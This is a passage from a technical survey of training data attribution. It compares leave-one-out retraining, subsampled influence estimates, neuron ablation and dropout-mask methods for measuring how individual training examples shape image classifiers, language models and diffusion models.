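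Feldman and Zhang also checked the selected training images by removing all of them from the full dataset and retraining. Over 100 runs, accuracy on the whole test set fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. On the 888 test images in the selected pairs, it fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, and this drop accounts for nearly all of the overall decline. The result confirms that the estimator had found images that affect accuracy, although the experiment removed them all together rather than one at a time.

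#### How this differs from leaving one out

Subsampled influence averages over smaller training sets, so it can differ from the exact LOO effect even with unlimited computing power. For example, suppose the digit network's training set contains two copies of the mislabeled 4, and a network classifies the image as a 9 exactly when it has trained on at least one of them. Removing one copy from the full set changes nothing, so that copy's exact memorization score is 0. When networks train on random subsets, all those that had that copy would classify the image as a 9, but only 70% of those that lacked it would, because only 70% had the other copy. The subsampled score is therefore 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

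The networks are also less accurate because each was trained on less data. On CIFAR-100 they averaged 72.3% test accuracy, compared with 75.9% for a network trained on everything. Larger subsets would bring the measurement closer to exact LOO, but fewer networks would be trained without any given image, which would make the estimate noisier. With subsets of half the data, the measure comes close to the Shapley value from game theory, which averages an example's contribution over training sets of every size. Feldman and Zhang count correct answers instead of measuring loss, so an image that makes a network more confident without changing its answer counts as having no effect.

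#### Retraining only the last layer

Feldman and Zhang also tried a shortcut that made training 720 times faster. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100 and recorded the activations passed to its last layer for each image. For every random subset, they trained only a new last layer on those activations.

The shortcut found 38 images with memorization scores above 0.25, whereas full retraining found 18,099. It still found 457 pairs in which a training image had a large effect on a test image, but in most pairs the two images did not look alike. The new last layers reached 75.8% accuracy after training on 70% of the data, almost the same as the original network's accuracy and well above the 72.3% of networks trained from scratch on subsets of that size.

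The likely reason is that the earlier layers had already learned from every image, including those left out of the subset. In ablation experiments, this is called leakage. Feldman and Zhang conclude that most memorization happens before the last layer. If so, retraining or switching off only the last layer would miss most of what an image contributed.

### From single examples to groups and distributions

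Much of the later work stopped using single deletions as its main test. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, describe LOO retraining as an idealized method with computational and conceptual problems in neural networks. They kept Feldman and Zhang's estimator as a baseline, with 512 networks trained on random halves of the data, but judged methods by how well they predict the effect of removing groups of examples. They trained networks on 100 random subsets, using 5 to 100 seeds per subset. An attribution method passes the test if the sums of its scores for the examples in each subset rank the 100 results correctly.

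Even the effects of groups are noisy, though much more so in some settings than in others. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) compared the variance between seeds with the variance between random training subsets. For an image classifier on CIFAR-10, the seeds produced 3.43 times as much variance as the choice of subset. For two language tasks, the ratios were 0.19 and 0.39.

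Measurements of single deletions should be even noisier. If the effects of individual images simply add up, choosing a random half of 50,000 images produces about 12,500 times as much variance in the result as removing one random image. Measuring the effect of a typical image in a large dataset would take more training runs than most experimenters could do. Feldman and Zhang could find individual effects because some images have much larger effects than the typical one.

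Mlodozeniec and colleagues nevertheless detected the effect of single deletions by averaging over hundreds of seeds in the concrete-strength experiment described earlier. They chose the seeds for the full and reduced training sets independently, so matching the seeds is not essential if there are enough runs. For each deletion, the retrained networks' predictions varied widely and overlapped almost entirely with those for other deletions. The distributions differed slightly, and only in their averages, and the estimates predicted these differences.

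The average effect across runs can also miss part of what an example does. In a small artificial curve-fitting task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found one point whose removal barely moved a network's average prediction but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. On MNIST, they found images whose removal made a prediction more consistent between runs without changing its average much, and they confirmed this by retraining without those images.

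These effects on consistency are largely separate from effects on the average. The researchers ranked random groups of training examples by each kind of effect, and the top tenths of the two rankings overlapped by 11% for MNIST and 8% for the concrete data, about what chance would produce. They therefore propose comparing whole distributions of outputs, using measures such as the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far one distribution would have to shift to match another.

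### One passage in the training of a language model

In *Learned, Then Lost* (August 2026), Speck and Shepard followed the effect of a single passage through the training of a language model. They trained 32 copies of the 124-million-weight GPT-2 from scratch on about 2.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). At step 200 of 9,536, they replaced one of the batch's 256 rows of text with a row containing the 194-token passage.

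The passage had three versions. One was about Jimmie Nicol, a drummer who briefly stood in for Ringo Starr and whose full name appears four times in the training text. Another told a similar story about an invented pianist, and the third consisted of random characters. A fourth group of models, the "twins", kept the original row. Each version had eight seeds. Within a seed, all four models had identical weights until step 200 and the same training afterwards.

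To isolate what a model learned from a passage, Speck and Shepard compared it with the model trained on the other fluent passage. The training data for those two models differed only in the 194 tokens, while the data for a model and its twin differed in the whole row. Fifty steps later, training on the passage had lowered the loss on it by 0.039 nats per token for the invented pianist and 0.044 for Nicol. A nat is a unit of loss based on natural logarithms, and a drop of 0.04 means that the model gives each token about 4% more probability on average. The loss was lower with all eight seeds in both cases.

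By the end of training, the differences were 0.0095 nats in the same direction for the pianist and 0.0093 in the opposite direction for Nicol, and neither was distinguishable from zero. For the pianist, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.025 nats. The original effect of 0.039 would probably have been detected if it had lasted, so it very likely shrank. For Nicol, the experiment had the same chance of detecting an effect only if it was as large as 0.079 nats, so an effect of 0.044 could have lasted to the end without being detected.

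At the end of training, the largest difference from the twins was 0.052 nats, in models tested on a passage they had never read. Speck and Shepard attribute it to drift shared by all the altered runs. Someone who compared only runs with and without the new row could have mistaken this drift for an effect of the passage.

#### Two measures of distance

Speck and Shepard also measured how far apart each altered model and its twin were at the end of training, and compared this with the gap between twins that had different seeds. They used two measures, the straight-line distance between the models' weights and the loss barrier. To find the barrier, they mixed the two models' weights in 21 different proportions and calculated each mixture's loss on text that neither model had trained on. The barrier is the most this loss rises above the straight line between the losses of the two models themselves.

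| Measure | Altered model and its twin | Twins with different seeds | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Distance between weights | 235 | 533 | 44.1% |
| Loss barrier | 0.148 | 4.93 | 3.0% |

Changing one row of text moved the model almost half as far as changing the seed did by the first measure, but hardly at all by the second. The proposed explanation is that the altered model stayed in the same low-loss region as the unaltered one but ended at a different point within it. Many settings of the weights in such a region give nearly the same predictions.

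The weight distance is therefore a poor measure of influence. It was about the same for all three passages, including the random characters, so it contains little information about what the model read. It also grew as the learned effect faded. It was only 1.4 at 50 steps after the change, and by the middle of training it had reached 92% of its final value. The ratios are also rough. Two networks can compute the same function with their units in a different order, which inflates the distance between seeds and makes 44.1% an underestimate. The barrier between seeds is so high that it may be close to its limit.

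These runs also help explain why matching seeds leaves so much noise. Ten steps after the change, the training loss of an altered model and its twin differed by only about 0.00007. By step 300, the gap had grown to about 0.01, then shrank slowly without disappearing. A tiny difference can thus grow into a general divergence that has little to do with the content of the passage.

The experiment used one size of model, one pair of fluent passages and a single exposure early in training, followed by more than 9,000 steps in which the model could forget. Its result doesn't contradict Feldman and Zhang's finding that networks memorize thousands of photographs, since an image classifier usually sees each photograph again on every pass through the data. Speck and Shepard also added the measurement of the passage to their original plan. They had registered in advance a test of whether the loss barrier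 differed between the pianist and Nicol passages, and they found no detectable difference.

### A poor standard or a noisy measurement

K and Søgaard concluded that LOO retraining is not a gold standard for neural networks. Mlodozeniec and colleagues consider it a sound quantity that takes many runs to measure. The evidence on repeatability, including some of K and Søgaard's own, favors the second view.

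Their letters seem to be the strongest case against averaging, because 20 networks per average did nothing to improve the agreement. But that is what one would expect if the signal were real and very weak. When the noise in each network is independent, averaging over $k$ networks should turn a correlation of $r$ between single networks into

$$\frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)\,r}.$$

With $r = 0.004$, as for the letters, averaging over 20 networks should give a correlation of only about 0.07. Reaching 0.5 would take about 250 networks, similar to the hundreds of seeds in the concrete experiment. The true correlation might also be zero, so the calculation doesn't prove that the letters had repeatable effects, only that 20 networks were too few to find out.

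K and Søgaard also argue that it is wrong to credit the whole final difference in loss to the removed example, because removing it changes every later state of the network and therefore what the network learns from other examples. But those later changes should be included if the aim is to find out what would have happened without the example. K and Søgaard accept that averaging LOO effects over many networks gives an example's expected influence, but warn that a small sample would be noisy.

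*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) defines "expected leave-one-out" as this average and identifies it with the average treatment effect, which a medical trial estimates by comparing treated and untreated patients. Researchers deal with variation among patients by enrolling more of them, and Li and colleagues followed the same reasoning in their experiment on GPT-2 small. They chose the deleted passages before calculating any influence scores, so their test was not limited to passages with unusually large effects. The test was small, however, with only 1,024 training passages.

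As an alternative standard, K and Søgaard proposed planting examples whose effect is known. They added a small mark to 100 training images of zeros and labeled them as ones, so that the network learned to call any marked zero a one. When the network misreads a marked test image, a good influence score should rank the marked training images highly. This test has a clear right answer, but it doesn't measure how well a score predicts the effect of deleting a single example. Removing one marked image would probably change very little because the other 99 would still be in the training set, so a method that correctly predicted this small effect could fail the test.

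Averaging does not resolve the earlier objections about duplicates and one particular network's mistakes, because neither is a problem of noise. Low correlations between single runs are not evidence for either objection.

Tests on groups of examples now have an alternative to averaging. Vary and colleagues train at least two networks on each subset, estimate the variance due to seeds from the differences between them, and subtract it from the total variance before calculating how well an attribution method agrees with retraining. With two seeds per subset, this matched the accuracy of the usual five-seed procedure with two to five times fewer training runs. The correction improves the estimate of overall agreement, but measuring any one example's effect more precisely still takes more runs.

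## Ablation experiments on ordinarily trained networks

Ablation avoids the repeated training runs that leave-one-out retraining requires. But ordinary training does not assign neurons to examples, so the experimenter first has to search the trained network for the neurons that matter for a given example.

### Flipping one prediction

Maini and colleagues ran such a search on ResNet-9, a small convolutional network. They put random wrong labels on 10% of the training images in CIFAR-10 and trained the network until it had learned them. For a training image $x_i$ with label $y_i$, right or wrong, they looked for channels that affect the difference

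$$\ell(f(x_i), y_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_j), y_j),$$

where $f$ is the network, $\ell$ is the loss on one image and the sum runs over a random batch of training images. Subtracting the average loss steers the search away from channels that every image needs. The search goes as follows.

1. Add random noise to five copies of the image and average the network's outputs for them. Without the noise, the search might pick channels whose removal flips the answer for that exact image but not for a nearly identical one.
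2. Use the gradient of the difference to estimate which channel would increase it most.
3. Set that channel to zero.
4. Leave the channel off and search for the next one, until the network gives the image a different label.

The researchers did this for 1,000 mislabeled and 1,000 clean images and averaged the counts over 30 training runs. Changing the prediction for a mislabeled image required ablating an average of 5.1 channels, compared with 15.7 for a clean one. More than 90% of the mislabeled images needed fewer than ten. Accuracy on the rest of the training set was also about 10% higher after changing predictions for mislabeled images than for clean ones. The gap between the counts explains the AUC of 0.89 mentioned earlier for identifying mislabeled images. A method based on how late a network learns each image reached 0.87.

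The counts are upper limits. The search never reconsiders an earlier choice, and a gradient predicts the effect of a small change better than the effect of switching a channel off, so a smaller set of channels may exist.

The counts show what a prediction relies on in the finished network, not what the training example caused. The search needs only an image and a label, so it would also return channels for a photograph that was never in the training set and therefore had no effect on the network. Similarly, leaving out one clean picture of a ship would hardly change how the network classifies it, because thousands of other ships remain, yet the search can still flip the prediction by zeroing 15 or 20 channels. The search also stops at any new prediction, whereas a network trained without the bad label would usually predict the image's true class.

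A low count is still informative, because a wrong label has no support from other images and so probably depends on few channels. The count could also be low because the wrong label only narrowly beat the true one, so that a small disturbance almost anywhere would flip the answer. The smaller damage to other images makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, but the count alone is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

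### Resetting one layer and training it again

Maini and colleagues also combined ablation with retraining. They reset one layer of a trained network to its starting weights, froze the others, and trained the reset layer on only the correctly labeled images for up to 20 passes. For most layers, including the last few, the network again gave nearly all the mislabeled images their wrong labels at some point during this training.

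The wrong labels were random, so nothing in the clean images would lead a network to label one particular frog as a truck. That information must have come from the frozen layers, which means the reset layer was redundant for memorizing the wrong labels. This is also a clear case of leakage, since keeping an example out of one layer's training leaves its influence in the rest. Feldman and Zhang's shortcut of retraining only the last layer failed in a similar way.

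If the wrong labels return when a reset layer is retrained, the other layers must contain the information. The reset layer wasn't necessarily essential if the labels don't return, because its training may have ended at a different solution. On MNIST, retraining the fifth layer after resetting it brought back more than 70% of the wrong labels partway through, but fewer than 10% remained at the end. The information was available in the other layers, even though the final weights did not use it. The experiment therefore can't establish the claim on Maini and colleagues' project web page that the fourth and fifth layers are more important for memorization.

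They repeated the test without wrong labels, using correctly labeled but unusual images that a network tends to get wrong unless it has trained on them. Whichever layer they retrained on typical images, the network recovered full accuracy on the unusual ones. This suggests that the network stores unusual images even more redundantly than mislabeled ones, but the evidence is less clear, because a layer trained on typical images can classify some unusual ones without storing anything about them.

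Zeroing five channels can flip an answer, yet the network can do without a whole layer's learned weights if that layer is reset and retrained. Retraining lets the new layer learn to pass on what the frozen layers still contain, whereas zeroing gives the later layers inputs unlike those they learned from, which changes the answer. The network may therefore rely on the five channels to produce the stored label without storing it only there. Resetting just those channels and retraining them on clean images would test this directly. If the wrong label returned, that would show the rest of the network had kept it.

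### What to put in the neuron's place

An experimenter who ablates a neuron also has to choose a replacement value, such as zero or the neuron's average activation. Suppose a neuron in the digit network has an average activation of 0.7, an activation of 0.8 on the mislabeled 4, and a weight of 10 to the output for "9". On that image, replacing the activation with zero lowers the output's total input by 8. Replacing it with the average lowers the total by only 1, which is how much more the neuron contributes on the mislabeled 4 than it does on average.

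Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which a replacement harms a model. "Deletion" is the loss of information that the original activation carried about the input. "Spoofing" is the harm from the new value itself, which may make the model treat the input as a different one or put later layers in a state that never arose in training. To measure importance, they want only the deletion. They therefore replace the activation with the constant that does the least harm on average,

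$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_x\, L\big(M_a(x),\, M(x)\big),$$

where $M(x)$ is the intact model's output and $M_a(x)$ is its output with the activation fixed at $a$. No replacement that ignores the input can do less harm, even a random one, because its expected loss is an average over constants and no constant does better than $a^*$.

"Optimal Ablation for Interpretability" compares replacements on GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". Optimal ablation replaces a component's activation with the constant that minimizes the model's loss. For the median component, its effect was 33.0% of the effect of substituting the average, 17.7% of the effect of substituting the activation from another random sentence, and 11.1% of the effect of substituting zero. This suggests that most of the measured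 effect of zeroing comes from spoofing, in which the replacement value misleads later parts of the model.

The choice of replacement value also changes which components look important. Li and Janson made a reference ranking of components by replacing each activation with its value on the same sentence with different names. This ranking had a correlation of 0.907 with the ranking from optimal ablation, 0.825 with the ranking from averages and 0.590 with the ranking from zeros.

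To measure a training example's effect, an ablation would have to replace the neuron's activation with the value it would have had on the same input if the network had been trained without that example. Even the optimal constant is not the right replacement, since the right value can differ for every input. That value can be found only by retraining, and the retrained network may not have a matching neuron. A smaller ablation effect is therefore not necessarily closer to the LOO effect.

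Maini and colleagues replaced a layer's weights with those from an earlier stage of training and left the other layers unchanged. On CIFAR-10, the network gave fewer than 20% of the mislabeled images their wrong labels until the 30th pass through the training data, yet restoring the last layers' weights from before then had little effect on the finished network's answers. Using earlier weights avoids some of the disruption caused by zeroing, but they aren't the weights that training without the mislabeled images would have produced.

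### One neuron at a time or many together

Experimenters must also decide whether to test neurons separately or in combination. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, built a test with a known answer. They took 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, after their language models' training data ended. For each sentence, they chose a random 1% or 0.1% of the neurons in the layers they studied and trained only the weights through which those neurons affect the output, until the model had memorized the sentence. Then they counted how many of the chosen neurons each of five search methods found.

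One method zeroes every neuron separately and ranks them by the change in loss. Another, Hard Concrete, learns a mask for all the neurons at once and looks for a small set that is enough to reproduce the sentence. When the sentence was in 0.1% of the neurons and each method could name 0.5%, the two found these shares of the right ones:

| Model | Zeroing one at a time | Hard Concrete |
|---|---:|---:|
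| GPT-2, 124 million weights | 91% | 94% |
| GPT2-XL, 1.5 billion | 32% | 68% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 27% | 87% |

Random guessing would find 0.5%. Zeroing each neuron is the most literal form of ablation, but it was much less accurate in the two larger models. Chang and colleagues attribute Hard Concrete's advantage to learning which neurons matter together. This helps partly because a neuron with a backup looks unimportant when tested alone.

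Planting a sentence also provides an exact counterfactual, which is rare for a language model, because the model before the extra training is the model without the sentence. Restoring the old weights of the chosen neurons would bring that model back, but zeroing those neurons would also remove whatever their old weights contributed. Ablation is therefore not equivalent to leaving the sentence out, even if we know exactly where it is stored.

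### Neurons shared by many texts and images

Chang and colleagues also searched for text that models had memorized during their original training. They collected 505 passages for each of two Pythia models and 105 for GPT2-XL, including poems, software licenses and contact details. For each passage, they zeroed the neurons that a method ranked highest, then measured how many words or word pieces the model still predicted correctly, both in that passage and in the other memorized ones. With 0.5% of the neurons off in each layer except the lowest, accuracy fell by these percentages:

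| Method | GPT2-XL, target passage | GPT2-XL, other passages | Pythia 2.8B, target passage | Pythia 2.8B, other passages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hard Concrete | 57.1 | 4.8 | 53.2 | 10.5 |
| Slimming, a similar learned mask | 57.8 | 6.4 | 45.1 | 7.0 |
| Zeroing one at a time | 46.1 | 4.8 | 25.9 | 2.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 40.8 | 3.4 | 30.3 | 2.1 |
| Largest activations | 29.5 | 4.7 | 25.5 | 6.1 |
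| Random neurons | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Every method found neurons that mattered far more to the target than to other passages. But the methods that erased more of the target also tended to do more damage elsewhere. In the larger Pythia model, with 6.9 billion weights, Hard Concrete lowered accuracy by 57.7% on the target and 14.7% on the other passages.

Ablating the neurons for one mailing address also made GPT2-XL worse at reproducing other addresses, and there was similar overlap among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Chang and colleagues suggest that Hard Concrete may fail to isolate the right neurons, or that the model may use the same neurons for related texts. In the second case, no search could find neurons used for only one address.

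The problem of duplicates arises here too, because a famous quotation or a standard software license probably appears in the training data many times.

Image generators show the same pattern. In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) studied Stable Diffusion v1.4, which makes pictures from written prompts and, for some of them, reproduces a training image almost exactly. Their search first zeroes the neurons whose activations are unusual on such a prompt, adding more until the copying stops. It then switches them back on one at a time and drops from the list any neuron that makes no difference. This order keeps redundant neurons on the list, because if either of two neurons is enough to trigger the copying, switching either one back on restores it.

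The median number of neurons was four for prompts that produced exact copies and 21 for prompts that reproduced only part of an image, such as its layout. For 28 prompts, a single neuron was enough. Ablation lowered the typical similarity (where 1 is a perfect match) between the exact copies and their training images from 0.83 to 0.09. Zeroing the same number of random neurons left it at 0.80. Image quality on other prompts hardly changed, even with 750 neurons ablated.

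But multiple images shared some of these neurons. Two neurons accounted for 17% of the prompts that produced exact copies, one mainly for pictures of people and the other for podcast covers. *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located* (2024) likewise reports that searches using different sets of memorized prompts found very similar neurons, and presents this as evidence that memorization has a definite location in the model. If it does, many images share that location, so it is a poor guide to what any one of them contributed.

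Switching off the neurons also left much of the memory in place. *Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025) describes a later test in which all five *Finding NeMo* researchers took part. After ablation, the original prompts mostly stopped producing copies, but other inputs could still make the model reproduce nearly all of the images. Searching for such inputs almost never reproduced images that the model had not memorized, so the copies must have come from the remaining weights. The searches for weights to ablate also chose different weights for different inputs that led to the same image, and these sets of weights overlapped about as much as the sets chosen for different images.

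Hintersdorf and colleagues had already suggested that the neurons they identified trigger the copying while other parts of the model carry it out. The later results fit that account. An experimenter who tested only the original prompt would wrongly conclude that the model no longer contained the image. Kowalczuk and colleagues had to adjust all of the model's weights to remove the images more reliably.

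### Changing the data to see whether a unit still forms

An experimenter can also start from a part of the network and use retraining to find which examples produced it. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) does this for attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones in a language model. It focuses on induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text and "A" appears again, an induction head makes "B" more likely.

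They ranked the training samples with an adapted influence function, which replaced the loss on a chosen input with a measure of how well the head performs its task and included only the head's own weights. They applied it to the period of training in which the head forms. Then they retrained four small Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million weights, through that period with the original settings, data order and seeds. In some runs they canceled the weight updates from the highest-ranked samples, up to 10% of the total, and in others they inserted extra copies of those samples.

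Removing the samples delayed or weakened the head's formation, and repeating them made it form sooner. Removing or repeating the same number of random samples had almost no effect. The ranking had therefore identified data that influenced the head. No ablation of the finished model could have established this. Eventually, though, the heads reached similar scores whether the researchers had removed or repeated the samples.

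The samples, many of which contained highly repetitive text such as XML or LaTeX code, were also largely interchangeable. High-ranked samples from other stages of training worked as substitutes, and samples chosen for one induction head also affected others. Even when Chen and colleagues canceled the updates from 95% of the samples during the critical period, the head continued to develop. They conclude that these heads are a collective product of the training data.

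Ablation and leave-one-out retraining would almost certainly disagree about a unit like this. The unit can be essential to the model without depending on any particular sample, because so many samples teach the same pattern.

The ranking counts only a sample's direct effect on the head's own weights. An induction head also relies on earlier heads, so a sample could affect it by changing those instead. The retraining runs include these indirect effects, but only for the samples the ranking selected. Chen and colleagues also applied the ranking to models with up to seven billion weights. Retraining those models would have taken too much computation, so they could only inspect the highest-ranked text.

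### Shifting activations to imitate training

Zeroing a unit is a crude way to imitate a change in the training data. Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, instead learn small adjustments meant to reproduce the effect of training on a particular subset of the data. Let $h(x)$ be the activations in one layer of the finished model for an input $x$, and let $o(x)$ be the scores that it gives to each possible next token. With the adjustment for subset $k$, the scores become

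$$\tilde{o}_k(x) = o(x) + B(h(x))\,a_k.$$

Here $B$, which all subsets share, condenses the activations into a few numbers, and the matrix $a_k$ turns these numbers into changes in the scores. The original weights stay fixed. The method has four steps.

1. Assign each training example to several random, overlapping subsets.
2. Train $B$ and the matrices $a_k$ so that each adjustment improves predictions on its own subset while changing predictions on other examples as little as possible. A further term in the loss encourages the effects of the subsets to behave like sums of the effects of single examples.
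3. For a new input, apply each adjustment in turn and record how much it lowers the loss.
4. Find a score for every training example such that the scores in each subset add up to that subset's measured effect.

The largest experiment had about 11.4 million examples and only 1,000 subsets, so infinitely many sets of scores would fit. The method chooses one in which most scores are zero, on the assumption that only a few examples matter to any one prediction.

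Dagli and colleagues tested the scores on 256 subsets of the training data for each of four language models, with 286 million to 1.38 billion weights. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.16 to 0.18. The best competing method reached 0.14 to 0.16 on the three smaller models and was too slow to finish on the largest, for which STRIDE took 9.9 hours. These correlations are low, although random variation between training runs may be part of the reason. They are also for groups of examples, so they don't by themselves show that the method accurately approximates leave-one-out retraining, as the paper claims.

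It is also unclear how closely the adjustments imitate retraining. According to the paper's introduction, they are fitted to the results of retraining, but according to the method section, learning them requires no retrained models. The training objective favors adjustments that improve predictions on a subset the model has already learned from. This is closer to training the model further on those examples than to removing them. The examples have already helped to determine the activations $h(x)$, and no adjustment to the output scores undoes that.

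A test with planted data gives more direct evidence that STRIDE detects something about training. Dagli and colleagues added copies of mathematics problems to a model's training text and checked whether attribution methods could trace the model's answers back to them. A gradient-based method found 62.1% of the copies, and adding STRIDE's scores raised this to 74.2%. A method based on learned text representations found more, but it did about as well on problems the model had not memorized (94.2%) as on those it had (89.8%), so it was mostly matching identical text. Such a match shows that a copy was in the training set, but not that the copy changed the model.

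## Single networks trained so that each example can be switched off

An experimenter can decide before training which units each example may change, instead of searching the finished network for them. The experimenter then has to check that the example's influence stays in those units.

### A fixed mask for every example

Kobayashi and colleagues introduced turn-over dropout, a variant of the common training technique called dropout. Ordinary dropout switches off a random half of a layer's units for each example at each training step, which helps to prevent overfitting. Turn-over dropout chooses a random half for each example once and keeps that choice, called a mask, throughout training. Suppose the mask for the mislabeled 4 turns on 15 of the digit network's 30 middle neurons. Whenever the network trains on the 4, the other 15 output zero, so the 4 adds nothing to the update of their weights.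 Each of the other images has its own mask, which typically turns on about half of the 4's neurons and half of the rest.

After training, the experimenter runs the network twice on the chosen image $x$. One run uses the example's own mask $m(z)$, and the other uses the flipped mask $\tilde{m}(z)$, which turns on exactly the units that $m(z)$ turns off. The estimated influence is

$$\hat{I}(z, x) = L(x;\ T(D, s)[\tilde{m}(z)]) - L(x;\ T(D, s)[m(z)]).$$

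The flipped half stands in for a network trained without $z$, and the other half for a network trained with it. Both halves double their remaining activations to make up for the missing units. Because the other half may be biased toward $z$, Kobayashi and colleagues also tried using the intact network in its place, but found no large improvement.

To see whether the flipped half had learned the example, Kobayashi and colleagues tracked the loss while BERT, a language model, learned from 25,000 texts to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Under each training text's own mask, the loss fell as usual. Under the flipped mask, it stayed close to the loss on unseen test texts and showed no overfitting, as one would expect if the flipped half had never trained on the text. But the curves average over many texts and test each text only on itself, so they do not show whether the method correctly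 estimates how one text affects another. Kobayashi and colleagues report no comparison with leave-one-out retraining. They checked the method by retraining only in the deletion of harmful film reviews described earlier, which removed 1% of the examples together.

The masks also add noise. Two random halves of a network generally have different losses on the same image, and the formula counts this difference as influence even if the network learned nothing from $z$. Averaging over several networks with different masks reduces the noise. Kobayashi and colleagues averaged the estimates from ten models when they looked for words that a small language model had memorized.

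### Accuracy and unmasked layers

With BERT, the researchers froze the original weights and trained only small added modules and the output layers, all with masks. The film reviews used for training did not change the frozen weights, so those weights could not carry any review's influence. Masking lowered accuracy from 90.0% to 88.3% with 5,000 training texts, and from 90.5% to 90.2% with 20,000. Masking every layer of BERT without the added modules made training unstable.

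Masking every layer was also a problem for VGGNet, a convolutional network they trained on CIFAR-10, so they masked only the layers after the eleventh. Accuracy still fell from 92.0% to 86.2%, but adding ordinary dropout brought it back to 91.3%.

Every image trained the unmasked early layers, so the flipped half included weights that $z$ had changed directly. Kobayashi and colleagues call this "leaky" but assume that the effect is small, because earlier research had found that the first layers of image networks learn mostly general statistics, which can be learned from even a single image. Later measurements cast some doubt on this assumption. Maini and colleagues tracked how strongly mislabeled and clean images pulled on each layer's weights in ResNet-9. The mislabeled images made up only a tenth of the data, but their total pull was about as strong as that of all the clean images, and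 no layer stood out. Liu, Lin and Jaggi (2021), in *Understanding Memorization from the Perspective of Optimization via Efficient Influence Estimation*, avoided the problem by masking all layers, switching off whole channels in the convolutional ones.

In the digit network, each weight is attached to one middle neuron, so masking the middle layer protects all the weights. But the constants of the ten output neurons are not masked, so every image changes them directly, a small leak that is easy to overlook.

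### An indirect leak

Even if the experimenter closes all these gaps, so that $z$ never updates any weight in the flipped half, $z$ can still affect that half through other examples. Kobayashi and colleagues write that the half is "not at all affected by z", which is true only of direct updates. The indirect effect is inferred from the method's definition, not from an experiment.

A toy network has four units, A to D, each with one weight that starts at zero. The prediction is the sum of the weights of the units that are on (this illustration leaves out the doubling). Examples $z$ and $y$ both have a target of 2, but $z$ turns on A and B, while $y$ turns on B and C. Each training step changes the two active weights by the same amount until the prediction matches the target.

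1. The step on $z$ raises A and B from 0 to 1.
2. The step on $y$ starts with B at 1 and C at 0, so the prediction is already 1. B and C each rise by 0.5, which leaves C at 0.5.
3. If $z$ had not been in the training set, the step on $y$ would have started with both weights at 0 and raised both to 1.

The flipped mask for $z$ turns on C and D and gives a prediction of 0.5, whereas the same half of a network trained without $z$ would give 1. Example $z$ never updated C, but it changed B, and this changed the error on $y$ that determined the update to C. Further training does not remove the difference, because C approaches 2/3 rather than 1 if the two steps alternate indefinitely.

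The trace in C moves the flipped half's prediction away from 2 rather than storing the target for $z$, so an experimenter who only checked whether the flipped half had memorized $z$ could miss it.

Masks with no units in common would block this path, but two random half-masks typically share half of their active units. Even two examples with separate masks can affect each other through a third whose mask overlaps both. Turn-over dropout therefore cannot strictly meet the no-leakage condition, even with every layer masked. The leak may be small in practice, since one example among thousands changes the errors on the others only slightly. To measure it, one could train the masked network again without $z$, keeping the seed and all other masks the same, and compare the flipped half of each network. Even if the two halves matched, the result would apply only to masked networks.

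Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, prove a related result for a stricter arrangement. In their simplified two-layer network, one example updates only the "memorization" units, and all other examples update only the remaining units. But every unit is on whenever the network makes a prediction, so the memorization units affect the errors from which the others learn. If training continues for $N$ steps after the example, switching off the memorization units gives a network whose output differs from that of one that never saw the example by at least

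$$N\gamma(1-\gamma)^N c^2 \lVert x \rVert.$$

$\gamma$ is the learning rate, $\lVert x \rVert$ is the size of the test input, and $c$ is the smallest overlap between any two training inputs, which the proof assumes is positive. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that the mismatch grows with further training, but the formula supports this only for about $1/\gamma$ steps, or 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. After that, the guaranteed minimum mismatch shrinks toward zero, although the actual mismatch may not shrink.

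They also tried this separation in a language model, using a technique from *Gradient Routing* (2024) that controls which parts of a network each kind of data can update. In one demonstration in that paper, half of a network's internal code for MNIST images came to represent only the digits 0 to 4, and the other half only 5 to 9. Ghosal and colleagues let stories repeated in the training text update only the memorization units, and all other stories update only the rest of the network. Switching off the memorization units harmed predictions on new stories more as training went on. This is consistent with the theorem, but the memorization units may also have held general knowledge that the model learned from the repeated stories.

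### Shared units and reserved units

Example-tied dropout, from Maini and colleagues, divides each layer into shared units, which are always on, and reserved units. Each training image is assigned a fixed random set of reserved units, and a reserved unit is on only when the network trains on an image assigned to it. All images train the shared units, so these should learn what many images have in common, while the reserved units should learn peculiarities such as a wrong label. After training, the experimenter switches off all the reserved units.

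Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025), in *FairDropout*, explain that each example draws its units from a common pool, so different examples can share the same reserved units. If each of 50,000 images uses 20% of the pool, about 10,000 images share each reserved unit.

Maini and colleagues trained ResNet-9 this way on CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN (photographed house numbers), after giving 10% of the images random wrong labels. The table shows accuracy before and after they switched off the reserved units. For mislabeled images, accuracy means the share of answers that match the wrong label.

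| Dataset | Mislabeled, before | Mislabeled, after | Clean, before | Clean, after | Test, before | Test, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3% | 3.1% | 99.9% | 90.8% | 79.3% | 82.7% |
| MNIST | 100% | 0.1% | 100% | 99.2% | 99.0% | 99.3% |
| SVHN | 99.6% | 1.4% | 99.9% | 95.8% | 89.5% | 89.6% |

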